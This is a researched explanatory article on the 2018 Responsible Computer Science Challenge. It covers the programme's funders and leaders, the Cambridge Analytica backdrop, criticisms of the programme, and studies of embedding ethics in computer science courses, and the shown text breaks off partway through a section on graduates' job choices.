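# The Responsible Computer Science Challenge: its 2018 launch, funders and rationale

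## The October 2018 announcement and what prompted it

Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies, four organisations with roots in the technology industry, launched the Responsible Computer Science Challenge on 10 October 2018. It was a competition for American university teachers to put ethics into their existing computer science courses. The funders planned to award up to $3.5 million in prizes in two rounds between December 2018 and July 2020. The programme later became the Responsible Computing Challenge.

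In Mozilla's *Announcing a Competition for Ethics in Computer Science*, the backers asked specifically for ways to change existing undergraduate courses at US colleges and universities, for instance by adding a reading or exercise on ethics to every class meeting, or by borrowing teaching assistants from an ethics department. Yoav Schlesinger, chief of staff of the Omidyar Network team behind the project, told the education news site EdSurge that he was open to almost any method but did not want new courses built from scratch (Nazerian, 2018, *New Competition Wants to Bring Ethics to Undergraduate Computer Science Classrooms*).

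That restriction rests on a distinction, present throughout the debate, between stand-alone ethics courses and integration. A stand-alone course is often the only ethics course in the degree, comes late, and is sometimes taught by another department. Integration, also called "embedding", means discussing ethical questions in technical courses such as algorithms or data structures, alongside the material that raises them. The backers funded integration. Kathy Pham, the computer scientist and Mozilla Fellow who co-led the Challenge, hoped it would produce a new wave of engineers in the short term and, in the long term, "a culture change in Silicon Valley and beyond".

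The launch came seven months after the Cambridge Analytica affair broke, and reporters reached for that affair to explain it.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm founded in December 2013, sold voter profiles to American campaigns and was part of a British group called SCL. The fullest account of how it got Facebook data is *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a complaint that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, brought in July 2019. The Challenge launched before the complaint, in October 2018, but the outline of the story was public by then.

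Psychologists at the University of Cambridge had found that the pages a person "likes" on Facebook predict that person's scores on a standard personality test. Cambridge Analytica wanted to predict voters' personalities in the same way. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher in the university's psychology department, was willing to help and already had an app registered on Facebook, which the firm needed. At the time, Facebook let an app collect data from its users and also from their friends, who might never have heard of it. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this access, but it gave existing apps, including Kogan's, another year.

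In the summer of 2014, the survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans to fill in questionnaires for a few dollars each. Partway through, the app asked for permission to download their Facebook data, and half of the participants refused at first. Kogan and the firm then added a promise that the app would not collect names or other identifiable information, but it still collected each user's Facebook ID, which leads to their profile. It also collected users' birthdates, home cities and likes, and much the same data about their friends, including names. Kogan trained an algorithm to predict personality scores using the people for whom he had both survey answers and likes, then ran it on the friends, for whom he had only likes. He and the firm then matched the scores to voter registration records.

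The FTC estimated that between 250,000 and 270,000 people used the app, and that Kogan reached another 50 to 65 million through them. In March 2018, DW summarised reports by the New York Times and Britain's Observer that put the total at 50 million accounts. In April, Facebook (2018) raised this to "up to 87 million", most of them in the United States. This was an upper limit, since Facebook had used as expansive a method as it could and did not know exactly what Kogan had passed on, according to TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*. Cambridge Analytica could probably profile fewer people. Fortune's *Cambridge Analytica Suspended From Facebook* (2018), citing the Times, put the number of profiles detailed enough to link to other records at about 30 million, and the FTC later wrote of at least 30 million identifiable US consumers.

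Facebook had known about some of this since 2015, when press reports led it to ban the app and demand that everyone involved certify that they had deleted the data. They provided the certifications. On 16 March 2018 Facebook's deputy general counsel announced in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* (Grewal, 2018) that the company had received reports that some of the data survived, and that it was suspending the firm, Kogan and Christopher Wylie, the data scientist who had blown the whistle. A day later Grewal added that it was "completely false" to call the affair a data breach, because people had knowingly provided their information and nobody had hacked anything.

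Grewal was right that this was not a hack. The interface that gave away the friends' data was working as its designers intended, which makes the case awkward for engineers. But tens of millions of people had "knowingly" provided their data only in the sense that they had left a privacy setting open.

Congress called Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, to testify. On 10 April he appeared before a joint hearing of two Senate committees. The senator who opened it remarked on how extraordinary it was for one executive to face nearly half the Senate, according to iMore's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg addresses Cambridge Analytica scandal*. In *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg (2018) conceded that the company had not taken "a broad enough view of our responsibility" and apologised. The next day, he told a House committee that Cambridge Analytica had obtained his own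 data too, Hendry (2018) reported in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg testifies before House committee*. Members of the two chambers sent more than 2,000 written questions, by Facebook's count. The Hill's *Live coverage* nevertheless judged that he had come through the Senate hearing largely unscathed. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, and in December 2019 the FTC ruled unanimously that it had deceived Facebook's users, according to LexBlog's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019).

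### The techlash

By then the mood had a name, "techlash", from "technology" and "backlash". Oxford Languages' *Word of the Year 2018* (2018) defined it as a strong and widespread negative reaction to the growing power of large technology companies, particularly those of Silicon Valley. It traced the word to a November 2013 article in The Economist, which Zimmer (2019), in *techlash*, identified as an editorial warning of a "coming tech-lash". The word is therefore older than the events that made it popular. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2018) included it in July 2018, with a citation from that January in which an Economist editor predicted that lawmakers around the world would turn on Facebook, Google and Amazon.

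Cambridge Analytica was only part of the backlash against technology companies. In August 2017 Facebook had shut down about 470 accounts and pages linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread disinformation around the 2016 US election. Zuckerberg told the Senate that posts from those pages may have appeared in the feeds of roughly 126 million people over two years, though this doesn't show that they changed any votes. At the World Economic Forum in January 2018 the philanthropist George Soros called Facebook and Google a monopolistic "menace", and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, compared technology to tobacco. In May the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a strict privacy law, came into force. Oxford Languages counted all three among the year's signs of the techlash.

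In an interview for TechRadar's *Mozilla*, Mitchell Baker, who chaired the Mozilla Foundation, contrasted 2018 with 2010, when web companies had looked like a tremendous force for good.

### What the backers said and what reporters added

The Challenge's backers never said that the Cambridge Analytica scandal prompted it. Mozilla wrote that code now influences which news people read, what personal data companies collect, and who gets parole, insurance or a housing loan. It criticized biased algorithms and broken recommendation engines that "radicalize users, promote racism, and spread misinformation", but blamed no company and mentioned no scandal. Omidyar Network's own release, preserved in the Computing Research Association's *Omidyar Network launches #ResponsibleCS Challenge*, described a growing consensus that the industry should get ahead of "unintended consequences". An open letter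 of support signed by 35 industry figures, now on the Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge* page, used the same phrase and also named no company or scandal. Tact may partly explain the omission, since the signatories included co-founders of Facebook and Instagram.

The company names came from journalists. Nazerian opened the EdSurge report with "major controversies such as with Facebook and Cambridge Analytica" before turning to the competition. (EdSurge disclosed that Omidyar Network was one of its investors.) Fox News' *Mozilla's $3.5M plan to teach ethics to coders* listed election meddling, harassment and data breaches, and named Facebook, Google and Twitter.

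The Cambridge Analytica scandal explains most of the mood surrounding the announcement, but it explains less well what the backers were trying to fix. A funder who wanted to talk about ethics in software had a far more receptive audience in October 2018 than two years earlier. But of the harms on Mozilla's list, only the collection of personal data and perhaps misinformation have much to do with Cambridge Analytica. Biased parole scores and recommendation engines that radicalise people are separate problems that would have existed even if Kogan had never built an app.

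Casey Fiesler, who researches technology ethics, pointed out in How We Get to Next's *What Our Tech Ethics Crisis Says About the State of Computer Science* that even a good computer science ethics class might never have reached many of the main actors in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Kogan was a psychologist, Wylie taught himself data science, and Zuckerberg left Harvard without a degree. The engineers who designed Facebook's data-sharing interface are better candidates for such a class, since many of them presumably did study computer science, but they appear in almost none of the coverage.

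### Ethics teaching before the launch

Computer science degrees already included some ethics. Fiesler explained in the same essay that, to earn accreditation, a US programme had to give its students "an understanding of professional, ethical, legal, security and social issues and responsibilities". Programmes could choose how to do this, and most departments used a stand-alone class, often at the end of the degree, after students had spent years learning what a computer scientist does and does not worry about.

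The idea of integrating ethics into existing computer science classes dates back at least to the early 1990s, when the National Science Foundation, which funds much of US academic research, paid for a project that brought together experts on computing ethics to decide how best to teach it. The experts ranked integration first, a stand-alone class within computer science second, and a class in another department third. Communications of the ACM, the leading professional magazine, published their recommendations. In its next issue, a department chair objected that "discussing the social and ethical impact of computing is not doing computer science". According to Fiesler, the stand-alone class was still the most common model a quarter of a century later, which suggests that a lack of recommendations was not what held integration back.

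Jim Malazita, who teaches science and technology studies at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, described an earlier version of this dispute to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Young engineers in the 1960s wanted courses on technology and society, but in the 1970s deans objected that such courses diluted the core of engineering and made graduates less efficient employees.

Malazita was running an experiment in integration, funded by the National Endowment for the Humanities. Computer science teachers at Rensselaer already used a data set on gun violence in New York City to teach introductory programming. Students wrote code to find where the violence occurred, then said where in the city they would rather live. Malazita kept the data and the programming, added readings on gun violence, and asked students what was wrong with framing the question that way. Colleagues in computer science liked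 the idea but worried that students working with messier data would not learn the formal side of the subject and would struggle in the next course.

Other universities were also introducing ethics teaching in 2018, though mostly as separate courses. Schwab (2018), in *Mozilla’s ambitious plan to teach coders not to be evil*, listed a joint Harvard and MIT class on the ethics of artificial intelligence, a class that the University of Texas at Austin planned to make compulsory, and another in development at Stanford. Schwab observed that many of these were one-off efforts.

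### Embedded EthiCS

Harvard had the most developed precedent for what the Challenge wanted. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) described it in August, two months before the launch. The programme grew out of two popular electives that mixed ethics with computer science. Their teachers noticed that even students who cared about ethics lost sight of it as soon as they had a technical design problem to solve. If that is right, one more lecture on ethics will not help much. The Harvard group wanted to make ethical thinking a habit by having students practise it repeatedly in the situations where they would otherwise forget it.

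The programme consists of modules that each take up one or two class sessions of an ordinary computer science course. An advanced doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy joins the course as a teaching assistant. The philosopher and the professor look for a topic already on the syllabus that raises an ethical problem, preferably before the semester starts, so the philosopher has time to learn the technical material. They develop case studies and an assignment together. The philosopher then leads the session, with the professor in the room.

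In the machine learning course, the philosopher first sketched some theories of what makes discrimination wrong. The class then considered an employer whose hiring procedure had a sound business rationale but, because of past injustice, gave results that tracked applicants' race. This is perhaps not discrimination on an anti-classification theory, which objects to treating people differently by race, but it quite possibly is on an anti-subordination theory, which objects to practices that keep a disadvantaged group down. The class applied the distinction to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and to a mathematical result showing that several plausible definitions of fairness cannot in general all hold at once. For the assignment, students designed a hiring algorithm that would reduce the racial disparity and defended their choices.

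Grosz and colleagues began with one doctoral student and four courses in spring 2017, a year before the Cambridge Analytica story broke, and had reached fourteen courses by spring 2018. They learned that students saw the module as part of the course rather than an optional extra when the assignment counted towards the grade, even slightly, and the professor attended.

In each of the nine courses for which the paper gives survey results, at least 80% of respondents found the session interesting. Fewer agreed that it had helped them think more clearly about the moral issues, with a low of 60% in the introductory artificial intelligence course. Students answered a short questionnaire straight after class, and there was no comparison group, so the results cannot show whether anyone behaves differently at work five years later. The Harvard group described the idea that repeated exposure builds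 a habit as a hypothesis, and wrote that they still needed a way to measure it over years and compare it with other approaches.

The other difficulty was staffing. One philosopher could handle three or four courses a term, which was roughly the work of leading two discussion sections. Even Harvard's philosophy department could not spare enough doctoral students to cover the computer science curriculum, so the programme had to add postdoctoral fellows and needed money to pay them and people to train them. A college with no doctoral programme in philosophy would have to find ethicists elsewhere or ask its computer scientists to teach the ethics themselves.

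## The four funders and the people who ran it

Harvard's programme needed money to pay philosophers, and the Challenge's backers could provide it. Three of the four backers were giving away fortunes from eBay, craigslist and Google. The fourth, Mozilla, makes the Firefox web browser. All four knew the tech industry from the inside, though they seem to have disagreed about how much was wrong with it.

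### Omidyar Network

Pierre Omidyar, founder of the auction site eBay, and his wife Pam started a foundation when the company went public in 1998, but found traditional philanthropy limiting. In 2004 they formed Omidyar Network as a limited liability company so it could invest in businesses as well as give grants. By early 2019 it had committed $1.4 billion to more than 700 organisations, about half of it to for-profit companies, according to *Inside the Omidyar Network, New Thinking About a Changed World* (2019), a profile in Inside Philanthropy.

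The organisation had championed technology for years. Mike Kubzansky, who became its managing partner in 2018, told the magazine that the 2016 US election had been "a wake-up call" about threats to democracy. Omidyar's leaders had also seen people use technology to amplify grievances and spread disinformation. In 2018 they held their first strategic review in ten years. That autumn, around the time of the Challenge's launch, they announced a strategy that was noticeably more critical of capitalism and technology.

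Paula Goldman had worked on "tech for good" investments at Omidyar Network before leading its Tech and Society Solutions Lab. WIRED's *Silicon Valley Writes a Playbook to Help Avert Ethical Disasters* described the lab as a year old in August 2018. Goldman preferred to compare social media to cars rather than to tobacco, as other critics did. According to Devex's *Humanitarians role in the risk and potential of tech* (2018), she told a philanthropy conference that year that a donor-funded movement had led carmakers to compete on safety. She hoped donors could do the same for technology.

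Omidyar Network said in spring 2018 that the Lab existed to make technologists "take broader responsibility for the implications of their products on society". Omidyar Network had just joined six other foundations in funding academic research on Facebook's role in elections. Facebook had agreed to share data with the researchers and would have no right to review or approve their findings.

Like the Challenge, much of the Lab's other work aimed to influence products by reaching the people who build software. The Lab paid for ethics materials for engineers at large technology companies, and Goldman told Santa Clara University that one of the best places to influence future products was "directly in the hands of those writing lines of code".

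The Lab's closest forerunner to the Challenge was Ethical OS (short for "Ethical Operating System"), a free toolkit that it launched on 7 August 2018 with the Institute for the Future, a think tank in Palo Alto. The toolkit has three parts:

- fourteen scenarios, meant to start a conversation about the long-term effects of whatever a team is building
- a checklist of eight "risk zones", which include disinformation and addiction, according to a summary by the law firm Foley Hoag
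- seven strategies for acting on what the team has found

Omidyar Network announced that nearly 20 technology companies, schools and startups, including Mozilla, were already trying the toolkit. It gave no evidence that any of them had built something differently as a result, though the toolkit was still in testing. In July 2020 the organisation released a successor, which Drinkwater (2020) presented in *Introducing the Ethical Explorer Pack* as a response to a growing movement of technology workers asking hard questions. Built In's *The Responsible Tech Movement Just Got Its Field Guide* described it as a set of exercise cards to help product managers and engineers make a business case for responsible technology.

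Ethical OS was for people who already had jobs and deadlines, and the Challenge would reach them earlier, as students. At the launch, Goldman said she supported it because making ethics optional wrongly teaches students that ethical thinking is "an ancillary exploration or an afterthought" and not part of writing code. She wanted technologists to "move purposefully and fix things", a play on Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things".

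Omidyar Network is still active, and its foundation arm had total assets of $412.8 million at the end of 2025 (Omidyar Network, 2026).

### Craig Newmark Philanthropies

Craig Newmark founded craigslist, the classified advertising site. His philanthropy supported journalism, voter protection, women in technology, and veterans and their families. He responded to technology's harms mainly by funding journalism. By May 2019 he had put $20 million into The Markup, a news organisation that investigates the technology industry, according to Inside Philanthropy's *In an Era of Tech Regret, Donors Want to Give Computer Science a Conscience*.

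Newmark's reason for backing the Challenge was that an engineer "can't predict all of the consequences" of what he or she builds, and so needs to understand the impact of new technologies. This is a slightly odd argument for an ethics course. If nobody can foresee the consequences, it would seem to make more sense to watch for them and repair the damage afterwards. Craigslist is a good example, because it took away much of the advertising that had paid for newspapers. It's hard to imagine a class exercise that would have warned Newmark of this, or to say what he should have done about it if one had. (Newmark has said that he doesn't feel responsible for the decline of newspapers.)

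His philanthropy no longer funds the Challenge. Mozilla's wiki lists it among the funders but marks only the Mellon Foundation as current.

### Schmidt Futures

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded Schmidt Futures to put what it called "risk capital" into promising people and ideas in science and technology. It seems to have been the least worried of the four funders about technology. Inside Philanthropy called it "pretty bullish on new technology" and mentioned only its interest in using technology to advance progress, while crediting Omidyar and Newmark with responding to the industry's power.

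Thomas Kalil, chief innovation officer at Schmidt Futures, said information technology was transforming the economy, politics and culture. The next generation of computer scientists therefore needed the tools to develop it responsibly, "both to maximize the upside and understand and manage the risks". An executive at any large technology company could have said the same, which may be why such different donors could easily support the cause.

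Mozilla now lists Schmidt Futures as Schmidt Sciences. In November 2025, Schmidt Sciences' *News and Updates* announced $18 million for researchers working to ensure that AI benefits society.

### Mozilla

Mozilla began in 1998 as an open-source software project. It consists of a charity, the Mozilla Foundation, and a company the charity owns, the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla had no billionaire backer, and most of its income came from search engines, mainly Google, that paid to be the default in Firefox.

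Mozilla was also the only one of the four funders with its own products to change. In August 2018 it added a setting to Firefox that blocks companies from tracking people across websites, and the following year it turned the setting on by default. Before the 2018 midterm elections it released a tool that showed Facebook users how political advertisers were targeting them. The tool worked until Facebook changed its settings. Mozilla also published a shopping guide that rated 76 internet-connected products on privacy and security, with a "Creep-o-meter" for readers' reactions. Mozilla (2019) described all this in its annual report, where it also listed the Challenge as part of its work on "more trustworthy AI".

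Kathy Pham spoke for Mozilla at the launch and argued that programmers must learn what software should do as well as what it can do. The Mozilla Foundation still runs the programme and now describes it as its flagship initiative in higher education.

### Who paid how much

The funders announced the $3.5 million as a single sum and published no breakdown. The closest evidence is a list of grants on InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group that tracks nonprofits. It shows six grants from Omidyar Network's foundation to the Mozilla Foundation: two in 2018, one in 2019 and three in 2020. They total about $4.06 million, but the list doesn't give their purposes.

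That is more than the whole prize fund, so at least some of the money must have gone to other things, such as staff or unrelated Mozilla projects. Omidyar could have paid for most of the prizes through Mozilla, or for a quarter of them. The list doesn't show how much of the prize money came from Omidyar, or what Newmark, the Schmidts or Mozilla itself put in.

### Who led the Challenge

Journalists mostly credited Mozilla. Fox News reported that "Mozilla wants to tackle the problem" and introduced the other three funders as its partners. Schwab's headline also called the project Mozilla's plan. Two years later, Freund's alumni profile *Kathy Pham, CS 07, MS CS 09* still described Pham as leading "Mozilla's Responsible Computer Science Challenge". The mistake is understandable, since the announcement appeared on Mozilla's blog and far more readers have heard of Firefox than of Omidyar Network.

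The project began at Omidyar Network, whose April 2019 announcement of the first winners described the Challenge as "incubated at Omidyar Network" and named two co-leads, its own Yoav Schlesinger and Mozilla's Pham. Omidyar had an interest in claiming the credit, but Mozilla's account is consistent with this. At the launch, Mozilla listed Omidyar first among the backers, called Pham a co-lead, and explained that the two organisations had developed the judging criteria together. So in 2018 the Challenge was a joint project of Omidyar and Mozilla. Newmark and the Schmidts provided funding, but there is no sign that they helped to run it.

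Schlesinger worked under Goldman, who led the Lab but was not one of the Challenge's co-leads.

Pham had studied computer science at Georgia Tech and at Supélec in France, worked at Google and IBM, and been a founding engineering and product member of the United States Digital Service, a White House team that builds government technology. At Harvard, she taught product management and co-founded a working group on ethical technology at the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. Her job on the Challenge was to work closely with applicants and winners. Years later, she said in All Tech Is Human's *Kathy Pham profile interview* that the biggest barrier to responsible technology was "the language gap between disciplines". The winning teams had to overcome much the same problem. Pham later became deputy chief technology officer of the FTC, the agency that had brought the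 case against Cambridge Analytica, and is now head of AI at a company called Revive.

Jenn Beard was the Challenge's programme officer by July 2019, when Mozilla brought the winning teams together in San Francisco. Mozilla Foundation (2019) listed Beard and Pham as Mozilla's representatives at that meeting and Schlesinger as Omidyar's. According to the Internet Society Foundation's *Jenn Beard*, Beard worked on Mozilla's grant programmes for six years before leaving in 2022. Beard therefore probably joined about two years before the Challenge began. Those programmes also covered wireless networks for places hit by disasters and the use of high-speed internet in education.

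Mitchell Baker, the Mozilla Foundation's chairwoman, publicly advocated for the project but did not manage it. She argued in the press that technologists need the humanities as well as technical training.

Over time the Challenge became Mozilla's. By 2022 the Mozilla Foundation was describing it that way in the title of *Crystal Lee will co-lead Mozilla's Responsible Computer Science Challenge*. Lee, then a doctoral candidate at MIT who studied the history of disability and how people interact with computers, also co-led the Harvard working group that Pham had helped to found. The next year Mozilla opened a second American round. Mozilla Foundation's *Introducing the 2023 US Responsible Computing Challenge Judges* (2023) called the programme Mozilla's and did not mention Omidyar in its opening account of the programme's history. Steven Azeka, a senior programme officer at Mozilla, leads it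 today.

### The objection that the remedy was too mild

In May 2019 Inside Philanthropy asked how serious these donors were. Its writer thought the Challenge made sense and education was a worthy target. But the funders had grown rich from the industry they now wanted to correct, and they had picked what the writer called "a gentle inoculation". Others were proposing to break up the largest companies with antitrust law, create new regulators, pass privacy laws or ban some technologies, but few philanthropists had taken up any of these ideas. The writer added that business schools have taught ethics for years and companies still misbehave, and suggested that donors who really wanted to make amends might try taking some power away from engineers and companies, as well as teaching them to use it better.

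The project's leaders replied that education was only one of many solutions needed. This is surely right, and it shows that nobody expected a few course modules to fix Silicon Valley. But it doesn't answer the complaint about money, because one can still ask why donors pay for the solution that costs technology companies the least.

A better defence than that reply is Omidyar Network's 2018 explanation that the Lab was only one part of its work and that a separate team funded policy, advocacy and independent media. The grants listed on InfluenceWatch support this. Omidyar Network's foundation gave $200,000 in 2018, and again in 2019, to the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. In 2018 it also gave $740,000 to Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance. It was still funding antitrust work in 2024. Grantable's *Omidyar Network Fund Inc* records $350,000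 for the American Economic Liberties Project that year. Newmark was also supporting efforts to challenge the power of large technology companies, according to Inside Philanthropy's profile of Omidyar.

The objection has more force against Schmidt Futures, whose money came from Google, one of the companies that antitrust campaigners most wanted to break up. Goldman's comparison with cars also helps the critics more than it helps her. Campaigners made car safety a public issue, but carmakers weren't left to compete on it voluntarily. US law has required seat belts in new cars since 1968. Still, donors can support both the Challenge and antitrust action. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, signed the Challenge's open letter and in May 2019 called for Facebook to be broken up.

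In October 2018, the Forbes columnist Kalev Leetaru asked the Challenge how it could make a difference when universities, publishers, funding agencies and employers had themselves largely given up on principles such as informed consent and the right to opt out. The Challenge declined to answer any of Leetaru's questions. The questions deserved a reply, since the researcher who collected the Facebook data for Cambridge Analytica worked at a university.

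## The argument for teaching ethics inside technical courses

The Challenge declined to answer Leetaru, but its backers had published their own argument. The fullest version is "Putting Humanity at the Heart of Technical Education", an open letter with 35 signatories on the Mozilla Foundation's website.

### The open letter

Most of the signatories were founders, executives or investors. They included Mitchell Baker of Mozilla, Tony Fadell, who invented the iPod, the publisher Tim O'Reilly, both founders of the ride-hailing company Lyft, and DJ Patil, a former US chief data scientist. Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton is the only signatory whose listed job is at a university, although the letter is about how universities should teach.

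Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the letter, as did executives of Adobe, Salesforce and Airbnb. No serving executive of Google, Facebook, Apple or Amazon did. Among the other signatories, Chris Hughes had left Facebook long before, and Mike Krieger had announced in September that he was leaving Instagram, which Facebook owns. Martha Lane Fox sat on Twitter's board but was not an executive. The letter therefore had little visible support from the companies that had provoked most of the techlash. They may have refused to sign, or perhaps nobody asked them.

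The signatories wrote that students must learn to reason about what technology "should or should not do", and that "the only way" to achieve this is to build social questions into the core technical curriculum. They wanted an understanding of code's human impact to guide students' decisions "from Day 1" and become part of their identity as engineers. At the launch, Kathy Pham argued that ethics should be an integrated "core tenet" of the curriculum, like the core computer science classes in algorithms, data structures and networking.

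For all this to produce a better industry, four things have to be true:

1. Technology does harm partly because nobody taught engineers to foresee it.
2. Teaching ethics inside technical courses works better than an optional or stand-alone course.
3. What students learn this way changes what they do at work.
4. Enough such graduates will change the industry.

The backers ran these claims together, but someone could easily accept the first two and doubt the others.

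### Baker's three proposals

Baker argued for the cause more publicly than anyone else, but she discussed three remedies. In an interview with the Guardian that October, she urged technology companies to hire more people with backgrounds in subjects such as philosophy and psychology. Companies could do this without waiting for universities to change.

In her December 2018 essay *The way we teach STEM is out of date*, Baker called for "an entirely new curriculum" to give scientists and engineers a shared vocabulary for thinking about their effects on society. She said she did not mean making engineering students take existing humanities courses.

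The Challenge paid teachers to alter existing technical courses, not to write new ones, so it did none of these things exactly. Baker still called it "a good first step" and agreed that integrating ethics was better than teaching it in stand-alone courses. Presumably she expected the new curriculum to grow out of many smaller changes.

### Did untaught engineers cause the harm?

Many computer science students can still graduate without any ethics teaching. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) cites a sample of 100 American bachelor's programmes, of which only 55% required any, whether in a separate course or inside other courses. In *How STEM Education Must Evolve* (Scientific American, 2019), Baker blamed "yesterday's STEM curriculum" for an environment in which companies developed platforms in isolation from their wider effects.

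Solon Barocas and danah boyd, who study the social side of data science, had disputed this kind of explanation in 2017. Their article *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice*, published in Communications of the ACM, drew on interviews with data scientists, who felt that critics ignored how carefully they already thought. Deciding whether a data set covers the whole population, or what error rate is tolerable, takes moral as well as technical judgment. Data scientists struggle with such decisions all the time but seldom call them ethics. When the interviewers used the word, many replied "this is not my area". One man couldn't decide whether to include people's gender in his model. Including it would let him check the model for bias, but he could claim that gender had played no part if he left it out.

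Barocas and boyd also argued that some problems come from conflicts between values, which closer attention cannot remove. They discussed COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending that Harvard's machine learning students also studied. Data scientists working with the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had mislabelled black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white ones. Its developer replied that the predictions were equally accurate for both groups. These definitions of fairness conflict, so a more sensitive engineer would still have had to choose between them.

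However, Barocas and boyd conceded that data scientists may be poorly prepared for the full range of ethical issues in their work, and added that "in truth, few people are". The informal networks that data scientists turned to for advice often did not give them the help they needed. The backers can still make the weaker claim that many engineers care about ethics but lack training, and this seems right. A course could teach them to check error rates by race and to notice when they are choosing between values.

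Teaching ethics inside technical courses probably couldn't train students to foresee everything. Baker acknowledged in the 2019 essay that a technology's implications are hard to predict, especially when other people can use something as flexible as a machine learning algorithm in unexpected ways.

### Integrated or separate?

The best argument for integration is that students need practice. Evan Peck, a computer scientist at Bucknell University, wrote that students in a separate course debate dilemmas but "don't get to practice formalizing those values into code", as The Nation's *Fixing Tech's Ethics Problem Starts in the Classroom* reported. The philosopher Shannon Vallor and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wanted students to get into the habit of asking how their code might fail and who will control it. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS rests on the same idea. Baker also criticized separate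 courses because computer science faculty taught only a quarter of those in an online collection of more than 200 syllabuses, and so she thought the rest were not tailored to technical students.

Casey Fiesler, who started that collection, took a milder view than the one in the open letter. Stand-alone classes let students dig deeply into complicated questions, and she told The Nation that "the best solution is to do both". If a department could not manage both, she would choose integration.

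Integration also depends on teachers who may not want to do it. Smith, Payne and colleagues (2023) used money from the Challenge to survey 138 university instructors, nearly all in the United States, for *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses*. Of these, 93% agreed that ethics in computing classes prepares students for their careers, but 51% thought that some computing topics have no ethical component, and 68% thought that including ethics takes a substantial amount of an instructor's time. Those who left it out said, among other things, that they had too much technical material to cover or that philosophers would teach it better. The invitation mentioned ethics, so instructors with no interest in the subject probably ignored it, and resistance may be greater than the survey shows. Smith and colleagues cited earlier advice to combine stand-alone courses with integration, and suggested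 that specialists could teach ethical theory in depth while modules covered applied questions.

The hardest case is the theory of computation, which studies what computers can do in principle. By 2023, Harvard had placed ethics modules in every major area of computer science except this one, according to Dougherty, who thinks the omission is a mistake. Theory students learn Rice's theorem, which proves that for any non-trivial question about what a program does, no algorithm can answer correctly for every program. After the proof, a teacher could spend fifteen minutes asking which companies sell content moderation or AI verification as if it could guarantee what the theorem rules out. This exercise is a good answer to teachers who say they have no time, though it is only a proposal.

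### What the studies of integration found

The Challenge also paid for research on what students think. For *This Applies to the Real World* (2023), Jarzemsky, Paup and Fiesler designed a programming assignment about Catter, a social network run by cats. Dogs are spamming it, so students write code to delete every post containing the word "dog". The dogs switch to "doggos" and "dawg", and the students must update the filter. When the dogs start insulting cats, the students add a tool that estimates whether a post is negative. They then watch a short video on how keyword filters miss hateful speech, and write about the weaknesses of their own code.

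Sixteen students at the University of Colorado Boulder reviewed the assignment in five focus groups. The recruitment notices did not mention ethics, which reduced the risk of attracting only enthusiasts. All but two thought that the video and the written reflection belonged in a computer science class. The coding part alone made students think of censorship and echo chambers, but few thought about harmful posts getting through before they reached the reflection. Some objected that they had not signed up to write papers in a technical class, or worried that teachers would impose their values. Others decided that real moderation systems were so flawed that it would be better to have none.

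The students were giving opinions about an assignment they discussed but did not have to complete. Their opinions show that teaching ethics inside technical courses can interest students, but not that students learn anything lasting from it.

The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* summarises three University of Toronto studies. In the first, from 2022, Diane Horton and colleagues added two ethics modules to a second programming course. Students' interest in ethics and their confidence in identifying and discussing ethical issues rose significantly. According to Somerset's *Notes on* the paper, 217 students took the modules and 624 were in a comparison group. The researchers did not assign students to the groups at random, the groups differed demographically, and the results relied on students' self-reports.

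In 2023 the Toronto team studied students who took modules in several courses and found that more modules were "not necessarily better". A modest number spread over a degree might be enough to sustain students' attitudes. Students' scores for interest and confidence fell between semesters and rose again after another module. This pattern is more consistent with the modules acting as reminders than with their forming a habit. If the modules had become part of students' identities, as the letter's signatories hoped, the scores should not have fallen so soon.

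A study of Northeastern University's programme, *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), also reported positive results from modules in computer science courses. The researchers acknowledged that the popularity of such modules had grown faster than the evidence that they work.

These studies don't show that integration beats a separate course, because none of them compared the two. Engineering educators once did, giving a standard test of moral reasoning to students in a full-term ethics course, students in a course with ethics modules, and a control group. Neither kind of teaching improved scores more than the control group's, so any improvement probably came from familiarity with the test. Berry, in *Ethics Test Results Before and After Ethics Training*, found that a stand-alone course on computers and society had no effect on students'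 ethics test scores, and that students came out slightly more "expedient" in some ways.

Modules seem to raise interest and confidence, at least for a while. Neither approach showed a benefit in the two tests meant to measure ethical reasoning or character, which is closer to what the backers wanted.

### From the classroom to the job

The study that comes closest to measuring real conduct offers little support for the backers' argument. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job, named the companies they had applied to, and said how much various ethical issues concerned them. If someone was worried about military work, for example, but had applied to a company with military contracts, the survey pointed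 out the conflict and asked for an explanation.

Respondents ranked pay highest of the six listed factors, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns lowest, at 5.01. Of the respondents, 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among those who had applied to a company involved in something that concerned them, only 55% said that the information made them less likely to apply there. One respondent would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Some thought that every large company does such things, and others that somebody else would take the job anyway.

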